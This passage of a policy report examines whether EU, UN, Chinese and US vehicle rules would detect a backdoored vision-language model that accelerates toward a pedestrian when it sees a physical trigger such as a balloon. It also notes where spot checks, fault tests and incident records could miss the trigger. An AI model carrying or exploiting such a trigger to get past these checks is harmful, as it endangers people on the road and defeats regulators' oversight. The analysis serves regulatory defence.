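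The carmaker next presents the safety concept, which explains how the car stays safe with and without faults. The authority spot-checks that the argument is understandable, logical and implemented in the car. This would be the best time to ask what happens if the model calls for acceleration towards a person, since the analysis has to cover tampering and wrong comprehension of the scene. A carmaker with an independent limiter could answer easily. But the question might never come up if the assessor chose other subjects for the spot checks.

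The authority then tests the car on a track. The car brakes for a pedestrian dummy that isn't holding a balloon, and passes. To check the safety concept, the authority must also simulate a fault in an individual unit by applying false output signals, and this test is more likely to reveal the danger. If the authority set the VLM's output to "accelerate" with a dummy 20 metres ahead, a car without a limiter would hit the dummy, exposing the danger even if the authority didn't know about the balloon. But the authority could instead simulate a fault in which the model sends no output. A car that stopped safely in response would pass, even though it had no protection against a confident wrong output.

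The rules require the assessor to ask about malicious software, and they require a demonstration that the car avoids pedestrians. Only a thoughtful assessor would combine the two and ask about the trigger object, because the rules don't require that question.

After approval, the carmaker must report at least once a year on the attacks it has detected and on whether its protections still work. It must also notify the authority of changes that affect the vehicle's cybersecurity, which should include new weights for the vision-language model. The authority can then accept the change or assess it again. If the car hits someone, the compulsory record includes the collision, its time and place, and the software version. It doesn't have to include camera images, so investigators might never learn that a physical trigger, such as a balloon, was present.

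Most of these questions would not arise for the supervised car because the EU regulation on driverless vehicles does not apply to it. UN Regulation 171 covers such driver-assistance systems, and a 2026 act published on EUR-Lex allows EU approval of them in unlimited numbers. UN Regulation 155 still applies, so the assessor would have to check that the carmaker had considered malicious software.

### How far the EU AI Act reaches

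Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the European rule that addresses these attacks most directly. It requires high-risk AI systems to have protection, where appropriate, against data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model err. A model that controls a car's speed near pedestrians would seem to qualify as high-risk.

However, the Act as adopted in 2024 largely exempts products that fall under certain older EU laws, including those on vehicle type approval. Article 15 therefore does not bind carmakers directly. The Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new technical rules for automated vehicles, but they bind carmakers only if the Commission includes them in those rules.

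The Commission has not yet done so for the robotaxi. The March 2026 amendment adds requirements for valet parking and extends the safety-management duties to every organisation involved in developing the driving system. Its recitals do not mention the AI Act, and it leaves the point on unauthorised access unchanged. Adding an explicit requirement to that point to protect driving models against poisoning would be a modest change, and would give assessors a reason to ask for the training records.

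### The UN regulation on automated driving

The UN's vehicle forum approved the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as common safety requirements with a shared method of validation. The rules come in two versions because some countries use type approval and others do not.

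The version for type approval is not yet in force. According to the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, the draft, provisionally numbered Regulation 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months, by the end of January 2027.

The rules rely more on an audited safety management system, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An assessor can therefore ask about trigger objects but is not required to.

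According to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), by the cybersecurity company AUTOCRYPT, the driving system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver in preventing harm that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and the approach to cybersecurity stays consistent with Regulation 155. A competent driver would not accelerate toward a child because of her balloon, so the accident is plainly preventable. Whether it is foreseeable is more debatable, but a carmaker would find it hard to argue that it isn't after Ni and colleagues published their experiment. To assess attacks themselves, the assessor would again rely on the Annex 5 list.

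GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* contains a proposal to broaden the cybersecurity incidents carmakers should report, from a compromised safety-relevant control unit to any identified cybersecurity threat to such a unit. A poster compromises no control unit, so a carmaker could have left it unreported under the earlier wording, but would find that much harder to justify under the proposed one. The drafters were still restructuring the guidance as a whole for a session in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

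### China and the United States

China sets its own mandatory standards. Its vehicle cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026 and combines a management system like that of Regulation 155 with technical requirements and tests. The industry ministry released a draft mandatory standard for supervised systems for comment in September 2025. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the national regulation on automated driving builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

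In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no authority reviews a threat analysis before the car goes on sale. The carmaker in the running example could sell either version without outside questions about its supplier. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) would probably act only after an accident.

The second version of the UN rules, a global technical regulation, could change this. AUTOCRYPT notes that countries can apply it through self-certification as well as type approval. In January 2026, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) invited public comments on the draft, including on conflicts with existing federal standards. According to the notice, countries in the underlying agreement are expected to start a national process for adopting such a regulation in whole or in part, and a country that decides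 it cannot do so must explain why in writing. The June vote therefore created no duty for American carmakers.

The other federal work concerns existing rules. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* presents research on how 81 federal safety standards apply to new vehicle designs, particularly those with automated driving. In 2026, NHTSA also sought to streamline its incident-reporting requirements and renew them for three years. These requirements cover both automated driving and Level 2 assistance, so they are relevant to both versions of the running example. They could help the agency notice several unexplained accelerations across a fleet, but only after the cars had begun accelerating at people.
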